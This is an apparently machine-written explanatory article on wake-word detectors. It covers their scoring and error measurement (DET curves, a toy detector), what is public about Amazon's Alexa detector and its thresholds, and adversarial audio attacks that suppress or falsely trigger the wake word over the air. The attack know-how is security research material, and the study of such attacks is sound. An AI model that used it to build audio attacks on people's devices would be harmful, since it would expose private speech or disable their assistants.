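# Adversarial audio against wake-word detectors: emulated models, false alarms and detection-error curves

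## How a wake-word detector decides and how its errors are counted

A wake-word detector is a small program that runs all the time in a smart speaker, phone or pair of headphones and checks microphone audio for one word or phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". When it detects the word, it switches on the voice assistant, and many devices then send the speech that follows to the vendor's servers. An error can force the user to call the assistant again or cause the device to start transmitting a private conversation.

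Most wake-word detectors of the past decade use neural networks, and someone who knows a network well enough can compute a sound that makes it give the wrong output. Such adversarial audio can activate an assistant when nobody has said the wake word, or prevent it from activating when somebody has. Vendors keep their detectors closed, so researchers usually develop an attack on a copy or a substitute and then play the resulting audio to the real product. To judge whether the attack also works on the product, readers need to know how a detector turns sound into a decision and how often it errs when nobody is attacking it.

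### From sound to score

The detector receives sound as a list of numbers, with 16,000 for each second in the "Hey Siri" detector that Apple described in 2017. The software cuts the list into short frames. *Multi-task learning and Weighted Cross-entropy for DNN-based Keyword Spotting*, a 2016 Amazon paper by Panchapagesan, Sun and colleagues, uses 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap and one second holds 98 complete frames.

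For each frame, the software computes a spectrum, the amount of energy at each frequency. It then groups the frequencies into bands spaced on the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. In their survey *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2022) found designs with 20 to 128 bands. With 40 bands, the second of sound becomes a grid of 98 by 40 numbers, a coarse picture of which frequencies were loud at which times.

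A neural network processes this picture a piece at a time. Apple's network takes about twenty frames, or 0.2 seconds, and gives a probability for each of about twenty classes of sound. These classes are the fragments of speech that make up "Hey Siri", silence, and a catch-all for other speech. One output is weak evidence of the wake word, since the "s" of "Siri" occurs in thousands of words. The detector therefore combines the outputs over time into a single confidence score that somebody has just said the wake word.

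The simpler way is smoothing, in which the software averages each class's probability over recent frames and checks for a high value. López-Espejo and colleagues describe a common method for phrases with several parts. The software finds the highest smoothed probability of each part within a sliding window, multiplies these values, and takes the nth root, where n is the number of parts. If "OK" peaks at 0.9 and "Google" at 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The basic method ignores the order of the parts, but later versions require the right order to reduce false alarms.

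Apple's detector uses a decoder derived from hidden Markov models, which treat the phrase as a chain of states that the audio must pass through in sequence. At each frame *t* the decoder updates a running total for each state *i*:

F(i, t) = max[ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) ] + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's log score for state *i* at time *t*, s(i) is a penalty for staying in that state, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the previous state. The maximum takes the higher-scoring of two possibilities, that the speaker is still on the same sound or has just arrived at it. The total for the last state is the detector's score, which peaks just after the phrase ends.

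In the final step, the detector compares the score with a threshold and wakes the assistant if the score is higher. Apple added a second, lower threshold. A score between the two does not wake Siri, but it makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds in case the user tries again. Many detectors also ignore everything for a short time after a detection, so that they don't count one spoken word twice when it appears in overlapping windows.

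### Why the model is small and sits on the device

A wake-word detector runs day and night, often on a battery, so it has to use little power. In Apple's account, the iPhone runs its first detector, a network with five layers of 32 units, on a low-power auxiliary processor. The main processor starts up only when that detector's score passes its threshold, and then checks the same audio with a network that has five layers of 192 units. In a later article, on the system in iOS 17, Apple describes a first stage that stores each network weight in four bits, and gives privacy and speed among the reasons for processing audio on the device.

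Some current research models are tiny too. *Tartar* (Bezaitis, Själander and colleagues, 2026) presents a keyword model for small chips with roughly 57,500 to 62,600 parameters, depending on the settings. The wake-word detector in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses part of a general speech recogniser, and that part alone has 20.15 million parameters, over 300 times as many.

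Computing the spectral features often takes longer than running the network. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) reports a detector that needs 15.4 kilobytes of working memory and 52 kilobytes of storage. Processing each one-second window takes about 370 milliseconds on a reference chip, with 361 spent on the spectral features and 9 on the network. For this reason, Bezaitis and colleagues skip the features and feed the raw waveform to the network.

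Because the first stage is so limited, vendors often add a larger check after it. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements* describe cloud verification, in which a second detector on the company's servers rejects words such as "Alex" or "election" that the device mistook for the wake word. An attacker who wants a full response from the assistant has to fool every stage, while one who only wants to keep it from activating needs to fool just the first.

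### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a spoken wake word or wake when nobody has said it. The miss rate is the share of spoken wake words that it fails to accept. In *Measuring Acoustic Performance of Voice Assistance*, Berol (2022), who until that year managed Amazon's certification of other companies' Alexa devices, gives the example of a device that wakes for nine of ten requests and so has a miss rate of 10%. Industry documents also use the term "false rejection rate" for this number. *An Amazon technical expert provides three acoustic certification-related tips* (Pinzon, 2023) uses it for Alexa.

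False alarms are harder to count. An everyday phrase such as "are you serious", an example from Apple's article on personalising the detector, may wake the phone, but it is unclear how many chances for error there were. One measure, the false-alarm rate per decision, divides false alarms by all the decisions the detector made on audio without the wake word. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector decides. Bezaitis and colleagues list earlier designs that run 2, 10 or 25 times a second. A rate of 0.01% per decision gives 0.72 false alarms an hour at the slowest of these speeds and 9 at the fastest, if each false alarm counts separately.

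Engineers therefore prefer to count false alarms per hour of audio. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2025), a study of keyword spotting from brain recordings, gives 0.5 an hour as a typical working level for ordinary audio detectors. Kim and colleagues' detector examined a 1.5-second window every 0.1 seconds, and they counted neighbouring windows above the threshold as one event. Using one set of recordings, they chose the threshold that gave the fewest misses while keeping false alarms at or below 0.5 an hour. On another set, that threshold gave 0.47 false alarms an hour and a miss rate of 4.51%.

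Even an hourly false-alarm rate depends on the audio the detector hears. A television drama gives it many more chances to make a mistake than a silent bedroom does. Kim and colleagues joined their test utterances end to end with no pauses, so speech was denser in their test than in most homes. According to Berol, Amazon's original test for outside manufacturers allowed at most three wakes over a 24-hour recording, and Amazon later cut the recording down to the short stretches where detections were likely. Apple used thousands of hours of podcasts and other speech because it wanted to measure rates as low as one false alarm a week, which would yield only about six false alarms in a thousand hours.

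Papers also report recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of wake words accepted, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of the detector's wakes that were genuine. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is high only when both are high. Precision and F1 change with how often people use the wake word, even if the detector stays the same.

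### A toy detector

A made-up detector shows how these numbers are related. It makes one decision a second, or 3,600 an hour. Its scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 when nobody says the wake word and 5 when somebody does.

Set the threshold at 3.5. A wake word fails if its score comes out more than 1.5 standard deviations below its mean, which happens 6.7% of the time. A background sound passes if its score lies more than 3.5 standard deviations above its own mean. That has a chance of 0.023% per decision, and 3,600 such chances give about 0.84 false alarms an hour. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

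| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarms per decision | False alarms per hour | One false alarm every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.62% | 22 | 3 minutes |
| 3.0 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 4.9 | 12 minutes |
| 3.5 | 6.7% | 0.023% | 0.84 | 72 minutes |
| 4.0 | 15.9% | 0.0032% | 0.11 | 9 hours |
| 4.5 | 30.9% | 0.00034% | 0.012 | 3.4 days |

With a threshold of 3.5, the toy detector would give about 20 false wakes in 24 hours and fail Amazon's old test badly. At 4.0 it would average 2.7 and usually pass, but it would miss almost one wake word in six. To meet Apple's figure of one false alarm a week, it would need a threshold of about 4.65 and would miss 36% of wake words. Real products do better because they separate the two kinds of sound more widely and check twice.

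If a household says the wake word twenty times a day, the toy detector with a threshold of 3.5 accepts about 18.7 of the twenty and adds 20 false wakes, so precision is 48% and F1 is 0.64. Raising the threshold to 4.0 increases precision to 86% and F1 to 0.85. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, would be misleading here because the toy detector scores 99.975% at 3.5, while a detector that never wakes scores slightly higher, at 99.977%.

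The toy model leaves out two things that matter later. It treats decisions as independent, but real windows overlap and their errors cluster. It also assumes that background scores follow a smooth bell curve, but real background audio contains words like "Alexis", which score far higher than that curve would predict.

### The DET curve

Each row of the table is one operating point, the pair of error rates that a chosen threshold gives. Plotting the miss rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a detection-error trade-off (DET) curve. Martin, Doddington and colleagues (1997) introduced the curve in *The DET curve in assessment of detection task performance* for tests of language recognition and of speaker recognition, where a system decides whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. They objected that on the older ROC (receiver operating characteristic)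 plot, the curves of good systems bunch together in one corner, where they are hard to tell apart.

A detection-error curve plots each error probability at its normal deviate, the point on a standard bell curve with that much of the area to its left. A rate of 50% lands at 0, 15.9% at −1, 2.3% at −2 and 0.13% at −3, so the axes stretch to spread out small error rates.

The toy detector gives a straight line on these axes. At threshold *t*, the miss rate is the area of a standard bell curve below t − 5, so y = t − 5. The false-alarm rate is the area above *t*, which by symmetry equals the area below −t, so x = −t. Therefore x + y = −5 at every threshold. The line has slope −1, and the 5 is the gap between the two means. A detector that guesses has no gap, so its line is x + y = 0. If the two distributions had different spreads, the line would be steeper or flatter, and if they were not normal,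 it would bend. Martin and colleagues therefore read a straight DET curve as a sign that the underlying scores are close to normal.

Papers on wake words often relabel the horizontal axis in false alarms per hour. The original plots stopped at an error rate of 0.05%, and the toy detector's false-alarm rate is already below that at a threshold of 3.5. Apple points out that the equal error rate (the point where both errors are the same) no longer means anything when one axis is in false alarms per hour and the other is a percentage. It is a poor guide for wake words anyway. The toy detector's equal error rate is only 0.6%, but at the threshold where that occurs, 2.5, it wakes by mistake every three minutes.

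An ROC curve contains the same information as a DET curve, but it plots correct detections instead of misses against false alarms, usually on ordinary axes. A good ROC curve stays close to the upper left corner, so a larger area under it is better. For a DET curve, which should stay close to the lower left, a smaller area is better, as Panchapagesan and colleagues note. On ordinary axes the two areas add up to one, and for the toy detector they are 0.9998 (ROC) and 0.0002 (DET). The ROC area is the chance that a randomly chosen wake word scores higher than a randomly chosen background sound. Its high value hides how mediocre the toy detector would be as a product, because most of the area comes from thresholds that no vendor would choose.

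Comparisons that single points leave open can also be settled with the curve. When Kim and colleagues shrank their detector to 12.66 million parameters, its false alarms fell from 0.47 to 0.26 an hour, while its misses rose from 4.51% to 6.72%. The smaller model may be worse, or its threshold may just be stricter. Changing only the threshold of the toy detector to move between the same two false-alarm rates raises its misses from 8.9% to 11.5%. Much of the difference between Kim and colleagues' two models could therefore be movement along one curve. The same doubt applies to any attack or defence for which only one of the two errors is reported.

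The best point on the curve for a vendor depends on how bad each kind of error is. In one speaker-recognition test, Martin and colleagues counted a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. For voice assistants, López-Espejo and colleagues judge the false alarm worse, because it can send private speech to a server. One measure in their survey, the term-weighted value, multiplies the false-alarm rate per decision by about 1,000 before adding it to the miss rate. With that weighting, the toy detector's best threshold is 3.88, which gives 13% misses and one false alarm in a little over five hours.

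### Sounds made to cause errors

The errors described so far are accidental. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often only slightly, to make a model give the output they want. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies the use of such inputs against a working model as an evasion attack.

Training adjusts a network's weights until it gives the right outputs for a fixed set of sounds. The attacker uses a similar method, but adjusts the sound and leaves the weights alone. For each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio, the attacker uses calculus to work out whether a small increase or decrease would raise the score. The attacker then changes every sample in the direction that raises it, checks the new score and repeats. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the samples, changing each sample by the same small amount would raise the score by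 that amount times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so many tiny changes could add up to a large one.

Attacks on a wake-word detector have two possible aims. A suppression attack makes the detector miss a genuine wake word, which raises the miss rate. A false-wake attack makes the detector accept something other than a user's wake word, which counts as a false alarm. In a false-wake attack, the attacker chooses the whole sound and when to play it, and can try again. In a suppression attack, the attacker has to spoil a word that someone else will say, in an unknown voice at an unknown moment, so the sound must work no matter when the word comes.

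What the attacker knows matters as much. NIST distinguishes three situations:

- **White-box:** the attacker knows the system fully, including its design and training data, and can compute the pushes exactly.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker knows part of it, for example the design but not the parameters.
- **Black-box:** the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside and at most can send in inputs and see what comes out.

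A commercial smart speaker is close to a restrictive black-box case, because the buyer sees only whether the device wakes, not the detector's score. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats white-box results as an upper bound on what an attack can do, since real products rarely expose their internal workings.

An attacker who cannot see inside a closed system can compute an attack on another model and then try it on the closed one. The attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was computed on. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a strict version for speech recognisers, in which the attacker has full access to a public model and none to the target, computes the sound on the public model alone, and only afterwards measures the damage on the target. The model used to compute the attack can be an emulated model, which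 the attacker builds from published descriptions of the closed detector's design, or a substitute model, which the attacker trains on the closed system's outputs for test inputs. Training a substitute can take a great many test inputs, as *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) notes. In both cases the attack is white-box against the copy, but the original may not have the same weak spots.

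### From a file to a room

The simplest attacks alter an audio file and feed it straight to the model, so every sample arrives exactly as computed. An attack on a smart speaker has to travel from a loudspeaker, across a room and into the device's microphones. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes how the sound weakens on the way, echoes arrive by several paths and noise is added. The loudspeaker and microphones also colour the sound, and the attacker can't control where in it the detector's frames will begin. These effects tend to destroy a pattern of tiny, exact changes.

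Attackers respond by simulating many rooms and devices while computing the sound, and keeping only changes that work in all of them. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) measured how much each part of this method contributes. The attack targeted an open speech recogniser, using a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's microphone, and succeeded only if the false transcript was word-perfect. The full method simulated over 700 rooms, the limited frequency range of cheap devices and random shifts in timing, and it penalised changes that a listener could hear. It worked in four plays out of ten. That fell to two without the frequency limits, one without the time shifts and none without the simulated rooms. Surprisingly, no version worked without the penalty for audible changes.

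Ten plays of one sound per setting is thin evidence, and an older experiment differs in the details. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), the plain file attack also failed when played aloud, but adding a frequency filter and random noise was enough to make it work without any simulated rooms. The evidence that rooms and devices matter is much stronger than the evidence about which matters most. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports attacks that mostly worked in simulated rooms but had minimal success in a real one; the suspected cause was the loudspeaker and microphone. The 2025 survey of voice authentication cites an attack on speaker recognition that succeeded 98% of the time as a file and 50% over the air.

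None of these four experiments tested an attack on a wake-word detector. A transcription attack has to get every word right, which is harder than pushing one score across a threshold, so the experiments' success rates may understate what is possible against a smart speaker. But Protopopov had the recogniser's exact weights and still failed in six plays out of ten.

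## What outsiders knew about the Alexa detector

To attack an Amazon Echo using a copy of its wake-word detector, an attacker needs to know how the original works. Between 2016 and 2018, Amazon's engineers published several papers describing the Alexa detector's networks and how they trained them, but they withheld how often the detector gives false alarms. In 2020, researchers in Bochum, Germany, reported what they had found inside one Echo after taking full control of its software. Their findings included the detector's thresholds, but not the error rates that those thresholds produce.

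### The 2016 design

Panchapagesan and colleagues split "Alexa" into six phones, or speech sounds: AX, L, EH, K, S and AX, where AX is the weak vowel at either end. Their network scores every frame for each phone, and a decoder based, like Apple's, on hidden Markov models looks for the six in order. The decoder also has a background model, with one state for other speech and one for anything that isn't speech. It can match a stretch of audio either to the background or to progress along the chain of phones, and it reports a wake word when it reaches the last phone.

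The detector therefore compares two explanations of the audio, "Alexa" and background. In principle, a suppression attack can make the audio fit the phones of "Alexa" less well or fit the background states better.

The main new idea in the 2016 paper was multi-task training. The network learned to recognise the phones of "Alexa" and, at the same time, the much finer set of speech sounds that a full speech recogniser uses. The training procedure minimised a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

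L = γ · L(wake word) + (1 − γ) · L(general speech)

A weight γ of 0.9 worked best on the larger training sets. The two tasks shared three hidden layers, and each had one more of its own. The general-speech task makes the shared layers represent speech broadly, which keeps them from overfitting to the recordings of "Alexa". The engineers can remove the general-speech branch after training, so it adds nothing to what the device has to run.

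Panchapagesan and colleagues also started from the weights of a network already trained for general speech recognition, and they counted errors on wake-word frames 1.5 times as heavily as other errors. Compared with a network that used none of the three techniques, starting from the trained weights reduced the area under the DET curve by 17%. Adding multi-task training increased the reduction to 23%, and counting wake-word errors more heavily increased it to 26%.

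### The hidden false-alarm scale

The paper plots false-alarm rates only as multiples of x, a number Amazon never disclosed, because of the "sensitive nature of this information". The areas behind the 26% are therefore known only as 0.239x and 0.176x.

If someone published the toy detector's curve this way, they might label the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 3.5 as 1x. Readers could see that lowering the threshold to 3.0 raises false alarms to 5.8x and cuts misses from 6.7% to 2.3%. But they couldn't tell whether 1x meant 0.84 false alarms an hour, which would be irritating, or one a month, which would be excellent.

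An outsider can estimate the detector's average miss rate in the test, but not how many false alarms Amazon accepted in return. Panchapagesan and colleagues measured the area under the curve between 0.5x and 5x, a strip 4.5x wide. If they used linear axes, dividing the area by the width cancels x and gives an average miss rate of 5.3% for the plain network and 3.9% for the improved one.

Anyone building an emulated model therefore can't check whether the copy is as strict as the product. If the copy's threshold is too strict, even weak interference will push a wake word's score below it, and a suppression attack will look more powerful than it is against a real Echo. Amazon's old certification limit applied to other companies' devices, so it doesn't supply the missing number. Berol notes that Echo devices have their own tests, about which less is public.

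### Raw audio and highway networks

The 2016 network received log-mel features, the coarse grid of frequencies and times that most detectors use. In *Direct Modeling of Raw Audio with DNNs for Wake Word Detection* (2017), Kumatani, Panchapagesan and colleagues replaced these features with a small network that takes the waveform as input. It turns each 25-millisecond frame into a short list of numbers at a narrow "bottleneck" layer. A second network classifies the sound using the lists from the current frame, the 20 before it and the 10 after it. The engineers found that the small network's first layer had learned filters that pick out bands of frequencies, so it partly reproduced the features it replaced.

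The area under the DET curve fell by about 12%, with 1.08 million parameters against 1.09 million for the log-mel version. The result depended on training the feature network first, then the classifier, then both together. When trained conventionally, the same design did worse than the log-mel version. It also needed a lot of data, whereas the log-mel network stopped improving at about a quarter of the training set, which held several thousand hours of speech from several hundred thousand people. On the final test set, Kumatani and colleagues hid the scales of both the miss rate and the false alarms, so nobody can repeat the averaging trick there.

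Guo, Kumatani and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Delayed Bottleneck Highway Networks Using A DFT Feature for Keyword Spotting*, removed the need for training in stages. They kept the bottleneck but built the network from highway blocks. In such a block, a learned gate g between 0 and 1 decides how much of the input x to transform and how much to pass on unchanged:

output = g · h(x) + (1 − g) · x

Here h(x) is what an ordinary layer would compute. Deep networks of this kind are easier to train because part of the signal can skip a layer. The network also took a different input, the complex spectrum of each frame, which keeps each frequency's strength and phase (its position in the cycle).

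This design reduced the area by about 20%. Guo and colleagues measured the gain against a log-mel network, as Kumatani and colleagues had done, so the 12% and 20% reductions can't be added together. If the two tests were comparable, the highway network's area was about 9% smaller than the 2017 design's. The 26% reduction from 2016 was measured against a different baseline, a network without multi-task training.

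### A second stage on the device

Wu, Panchapagesan and colleagues (2018), in *Monophone-based Background Modeling for Two-stage On-device Wake Word Detection*, described a detector that checks twice before it contacts the cloud. The first stage, a network and decoder like the one from 2016, proposes a candidate when the wake-word explanation scores higher than the background explanation by more than a threshold. The second stage is a small network that examines the whole candidate, using measurements such as each phone's duration and the first stage's confidence in it. By itself, the second stage removed about 67% of the first stage's false alarms.

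The paper's new idea was a more detailed background model. Wu and colleagues replaced the single state for "other speech" with 44 monophones, or basic speech sounds. The second stage could then measure how well each piece of the candidate matched each sound, increasing its measurements from 67 to 375. If a speaker says something close to "Alexa" with a wrong vowel in the middle, one of the 44 sounds should match that vowel better than EH does.

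Wu and colleagues' poster gives actual miss rates, measured on about 30,000 wake words. At a false-alarm level of 2y, where y is another hidden constant, the miss rate fell from 5.1% to 4.3%. At a miss rate of 4%, false alarms fell 37%, from 3.71y to 2.35y. These figures are close to the averages calculated from the 2016 areas, although the test sets differ. The poster also gives the first stage's operating point as "recall at around 0.02". This must mean a miss rate of 2%, since a detector with 2% recall would be useless. The second stage therefore caused a little over half of the misses at the 4.3% rate.

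### Training against music

An Echo often has to detect its wake word while it is playing music. The device has the audio signal it is playing, so it can predict how the music will sound at its microphones and subtract it, a technique known as acoustic echo cancellation. Some music remains, particularly if the loudspeaker distorts the sound. This technique can't remove sound from a television at all.

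*Data Augmentation for Robust Keyword Spotting under Playback Interference* (2018) describes how Amazon addressed this by adding such sounds to the training recordings. The engineers took 3,000 hours of fairly clean speech and mixed popular songs, or audio from films and television, into each recording. They added echoes measured in real rooms and randomly varied the music's volume, from as strong as the voice down to a hundredth of its amplitude. They also tried music ten times as strong as the voice, but dropped it because, although it helped more when the device was playing something, it made the detector worse when it wasn't.

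On a test set with playback, training with music reduced the area under the DET curve by 48%, and training with film sound by 40%. These areas can't be compared with those from 2016. The false-alarm rates ran from 0.001 to 0.05, so no area could exceed 0.049 on ordinary axes, but the reported areas are between 0.089 and 0.170. The paper must use another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

It also warns that its false-alarm rates are higher than those in people's homes, because Amazon collected only recordings that had woken a device. The false-alarm tests therefore consisted of hard negatives, which are sounds easily mistaken for the wake word. Collecting recordings this way can also make the measured miss rate too low. Apple points out that its system keeps no record of attempts that failed to trigger it, so recordings from ordinary use leave out the utterances of the wake word that are hardest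 to detect.

Amazon published a method for making its detector resist interference from music a year before anyone generated adversarial music to stop it from detecting the wake word. Such an attack needs to work better than an ordinary song at the same volume, so a fair test has to include an ordinary song for comparison.

### What a copy could and could not include

These papers gave outsiders partial, or grey-box, knowledge of the detector. The emulated Alexa detector in *Adversarial Music* (2019) was based on them and used highway blocks as its basic units. Its makers had only a small amount of wake-word data, while Amazon had thousands of hours of speech recorded in real rooms.

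Outsiders also couldn't tell from the papers which design a given Echo was running. Amazon's engineers reported improvements over their own baselines, but a better result in a paper doesn't prove that the company shipped the design. The designs also kept changing. In the Amazon paper *Accurate Detection of Wake Word Start and End Using a CNN*, Jose, Mishchenko and colleagues (2020) worked with networks that recognise the entire wake word in one step, without a separate decoder for the phones. They had to develop new methods to find where the word starts and ends, information that the older decoder provided as a by-product.

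*Wakeword Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Parthasarathi and Zeng, 2022) describes two on-device models of this later type, one with 2 million parameters and the other with 250,000. Each outputs the probability that a window of audio contains the wake word. The larger model takes 100 frames as input, about a second of sound, compared with 31 in the 2017 design. An attack that disrupts one phone at a time may be less effective against a detector that scores the whole word, though none of these papers tested that.

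### Inside a first-generation Echo

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) studied a first-generation Echo bought in February 2017 and running software from October 2019. They used a published method to get root access (unrestricted control of the device), then inserted code that saved the encryption keys so they could read the messages between the Echo and Amazon's servers.

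The detector is part of a speech engine called Pryon, which began as a modified version of Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. The group found separate models for the wake words "Alexa", "Computer", "Echo" and "Amazon", and the one for "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes. The detector used about half of the processing time on the Echo's 1-gigahertz processor.

The file size allows a rough check against Amazon's papers. A network with 1.09 million parameters needs 4.4 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter, or 1.1 megabytes at 8 bits. Wu and colleagues' smaller monophone network has 3.15 million parameters and would fit into 2 megabytes only at about 5 bits per parameter. This Echo was therefore probably running a smaller network, or a heavily compressed version of that one.

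### Thresholds and near misses

The Echo gives each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. Schönherr and colleagues found that it normally accepts scores above 0.57. It records a score between 0.1 and 0.57 as a "near miss", but the light stays off and no audio goes to Amazon. While the Echo is playing music or in a call, the threshold drops to 0.43.

This drop moves the detector along its DET curve. Schönherr and colleagues don't explain why Amazon does this, but leftover music in the microphone signal is a likely reason. Music lowers the scores of genuine wake words, which shifts the whole curve for the worse, and a lower threshold brings the miss rate back down at the price of more false alarms. The toy detector shows both effects if music lowers its average wake-word score from 5 to 4.5 and leaves the background scores alone:

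| Situation | Threshold | Miss rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No music | 3.5 | 6.7% | 0.84 |
| Music, same threshold | 3.5 | 15.9% | 0.84 |
| Music, lower threshold | 3.0 | 6.7% | 4.9 |

Nobody outside Amazon knows how much the difference between scores of 0.43 and 0.57 matters in practice. A score of 0.57 doesn't necessarily mean a 57% chance that somebody said "Alexa", and without the detection error tradeoff (DET) curve, outsiders can't tell how many wake words or false alarms score between 0.43 and 0.57.

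The Echo lowers its threshold only in response to its own activity, such as playing music. Music from a television, a laptop or an attacker's loudspeaker leaves the threshold at 0.57, and echo cancellation can't subtract that music either. The second row of the table therefore applies to an attacker who plays suppressing music from another device. If the same music came from the Echo, the attack would have to overcome both the subtraction and the lower threshold. But the lower threshold helps a false-wake attack, because a sound that scores 0.5 will wake an Echo that is playing music but not a silent one.

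The buyer of an ordinary Echo can't tell a near miss from a clear rejection, because a test sound that scores 0.56 and one that scores 0.02 both leave the light ring dark. An attacker who could read the scores on a rooted Echo would know which changes to a sound were helping, and could improve it step by step. While the Echo keeps near misses on the device, a Xiaomi speaker that the group tested appeared to upload them for a second check without turning on its light.

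### The check in the cloud

When a score exceeds the threshold, the Echo turns on its light and streams audio to Amazon, starting about half a second before the wake word. It also sends the servers the word's expected position in the stream. If cloud verification doesn't find the wake word, the servers signal the Echo to stop. This exchange takes one to two seconds, by which time the Echo has uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound. If the servers also wrongly detect the wake word, the upload can easily reach ten seconds or more.

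Besides being larger, the cloud detector can use the speech that follows the wake word, according to *An audio based wakeword independent verification system*, another Amazon paper. A detector on the device can't wait for that speech without delaying the assistant's response.

Amazon has verified the Echo's wake-word detections in the cloud since May 2017. Amazon's *Cloud-Based Wake Word Verification Improves Alexa Wake Word Accuracy* announced the check for other manufacturers' devices, beginning with the ecobee4 thermostat. TechRadar's *Amazon Echo devices are getting better at recognizing wake words* reported that Alexa devices from those manufacturers had had more false wakes than Amazon's own. A researcher's count of false alarms therefore depends on whether it includes every flash of the light, which shows that the local detector was fooled, or only answers from Alexa, which show that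 the servers were fooled too.

### Blocking known advertisements

To avoid responding to a wake word that nobody in the room said, such as "Alexa" in an Amazon commercial, the Echo stores acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of particular recordings. It compares the sound with a local list of these before it starts streaming. Schönherr and colleagues found 50 entries on their device. About 40 of them changed every week, mostly to match current advertisements for Amazon products. The servers compare the audio with a larger collection. They can also recognize a wake word spoken on live television, because many Echos send the same fingerprint at the same moment.

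The group saw the Echo report false fingerprint matches with commercials that weren't on its list. As a defence, fingerprints work best against a false-wake attack that reaches many homes at once, such as a sound hidden in a broadcast. They offer little protection against a new sound played in one home. They can't stop suppression attacks, because the Echo checks fingerprints only after it detects the wake word.

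### The same engine in other companies' products

Copies of Amazon's detector also exist outside Amazon's hardware. *Management of Wake Word Models*, documentation from the voice-chip maker XMOS, describes firmware that contains an executable copy of Pryon Lite, a version of Amazon's engine for other manufacturers. The wake-word models are separate files in the same package. Amazon's licence classifies the engine and its models as restricted material. Someone who has such a file is still far from knowing the design and weights inside it, but has something closer to the real detector than any published description.

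RDK Central, the documentation site of a software platform that also uses Pryon Lite, lists a function that sets the detection threshold when the engine starts. Manufacturers can therefore run the same engine at different operating points. An attack that works on one Alexa product could fail on another with identical weights because its threshold is different.

### Staged detection at Apple and Google

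Apple has published more than Amazon about how its detector's stages fit together. In the 2017 "Hey Siri" detector, Apple placed the small first network at the right-hand end of its DET curve, where it misses few wake words but raises many false alarms. This makes sense in any staged design, because a later stage can reject a false alarm but can't recover a wake word that the first stage missed. Apple's normal and second-chance thresholds are two points on the larger network's curve, much like 0.43 and 0.57 on the Echo. However, the iPhone switches to the lower threshold after a near miss, not because of music.

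The 2017 system then compared the voice with five phrases the owner had recorded, and Apple's servers made a last check for phrases such as "Hey Seriously". The Apple Watch had only one medium-sized detector, which ran when the wearer raised a wrist.

By the time of iOS 17, Apple had moved the entire process onto recent devices. The first stage still used a network and a phone-by-phone decoder, with 21 states for the phones of "Hey Siri", one for silence and one for background. A larger network then rescored the audio, and personal devices such as the iPhone checked whether the owner was speaking. Finally, Apple examined the full request in three ways:

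- One system looked at how uncertain the speech recogniser was about the words, since noise and unrelated talk tend to produce many competing transcriptions.
- Another judged from the sound alone whether the speaker was addressing the device.
- A third read the transcript and rejected sentences that only mentioned Siri.

A false-wake attack on this system needs a convincing "Siri" followed by speech that sounds and reads like a request. Apple's article gives no error rates for any of the stages.

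Google's documented design is similar. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (2017) describes a very small, always-on detector that runs on a low-power chip and keeps about two seconds of audio. When it detects a possible wake word, it passes the recording to a larger model on the phone's main processor. That model makes the final decision and can check the speaker's voice. Schönherr and colleagues found that Google, Apple and Microsoft, like Amazon, used cloud verification. In April 2020 Google began to let owners adjust how readily the assistant responds, in effect letting each household choose its own operating point.

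### The assistants of 2025 and 2026

The dated documents described here are older than Amazon's Alexa+, Google's Gemini for Home and the Siri of 2025 and 2026, and none covers their detectors. The Echo's threshold of 0.57 comes from software released in October 2019, and Apple's account stops at iOS 17. A more capable assistant doesn't necessarily need a new detector, because the detector still has to recognise just a word or two. But a smart speaker's age is a poor guide to which detector it runs. Apple's servers could already send new acoustic models to devices in 2017, so two identical products may behave differently if researchers test them a year apart.

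## The 2019 emulation of Alexa and the music computed against it

By 2019, Amazon's papers described the Alexa detector in enough detail for outsiders to build something like it. Juncheng Li of Carnegie Mellon University and five colleagues built an emulated model for *Adversarial Music*. They trained the model, computed guitar-like music that made it miss the word "Alexa", and played the music to a real Echo. The work grew out of a course project, and the students' report from that spring, also titled *Adversarial Music*, includes steps the published paper leaves out.

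### Why the group chose the detector

Other researchers had already computed sounds that fooled speech recognisers. Li's group tried several of these on Alexa and Siri, but both assistants still transcribed the speech correctly. An attack that worked might not have lasted, because the recogniser runs on Amazon's servers and the company can replace it at any time. According to the students' report, Amazon did so every week.

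The wake-word detector runs on the speaker itself, and *Adversarial Music* argued that Amazon rarely updates it. Two of the paper's reviewers asked for the source of this claim. The published version cites a May 2019 talk in Pittsburgh by Björn Hoffmeister of Amazon, but it doesn't give a figure for how often the updates happen.

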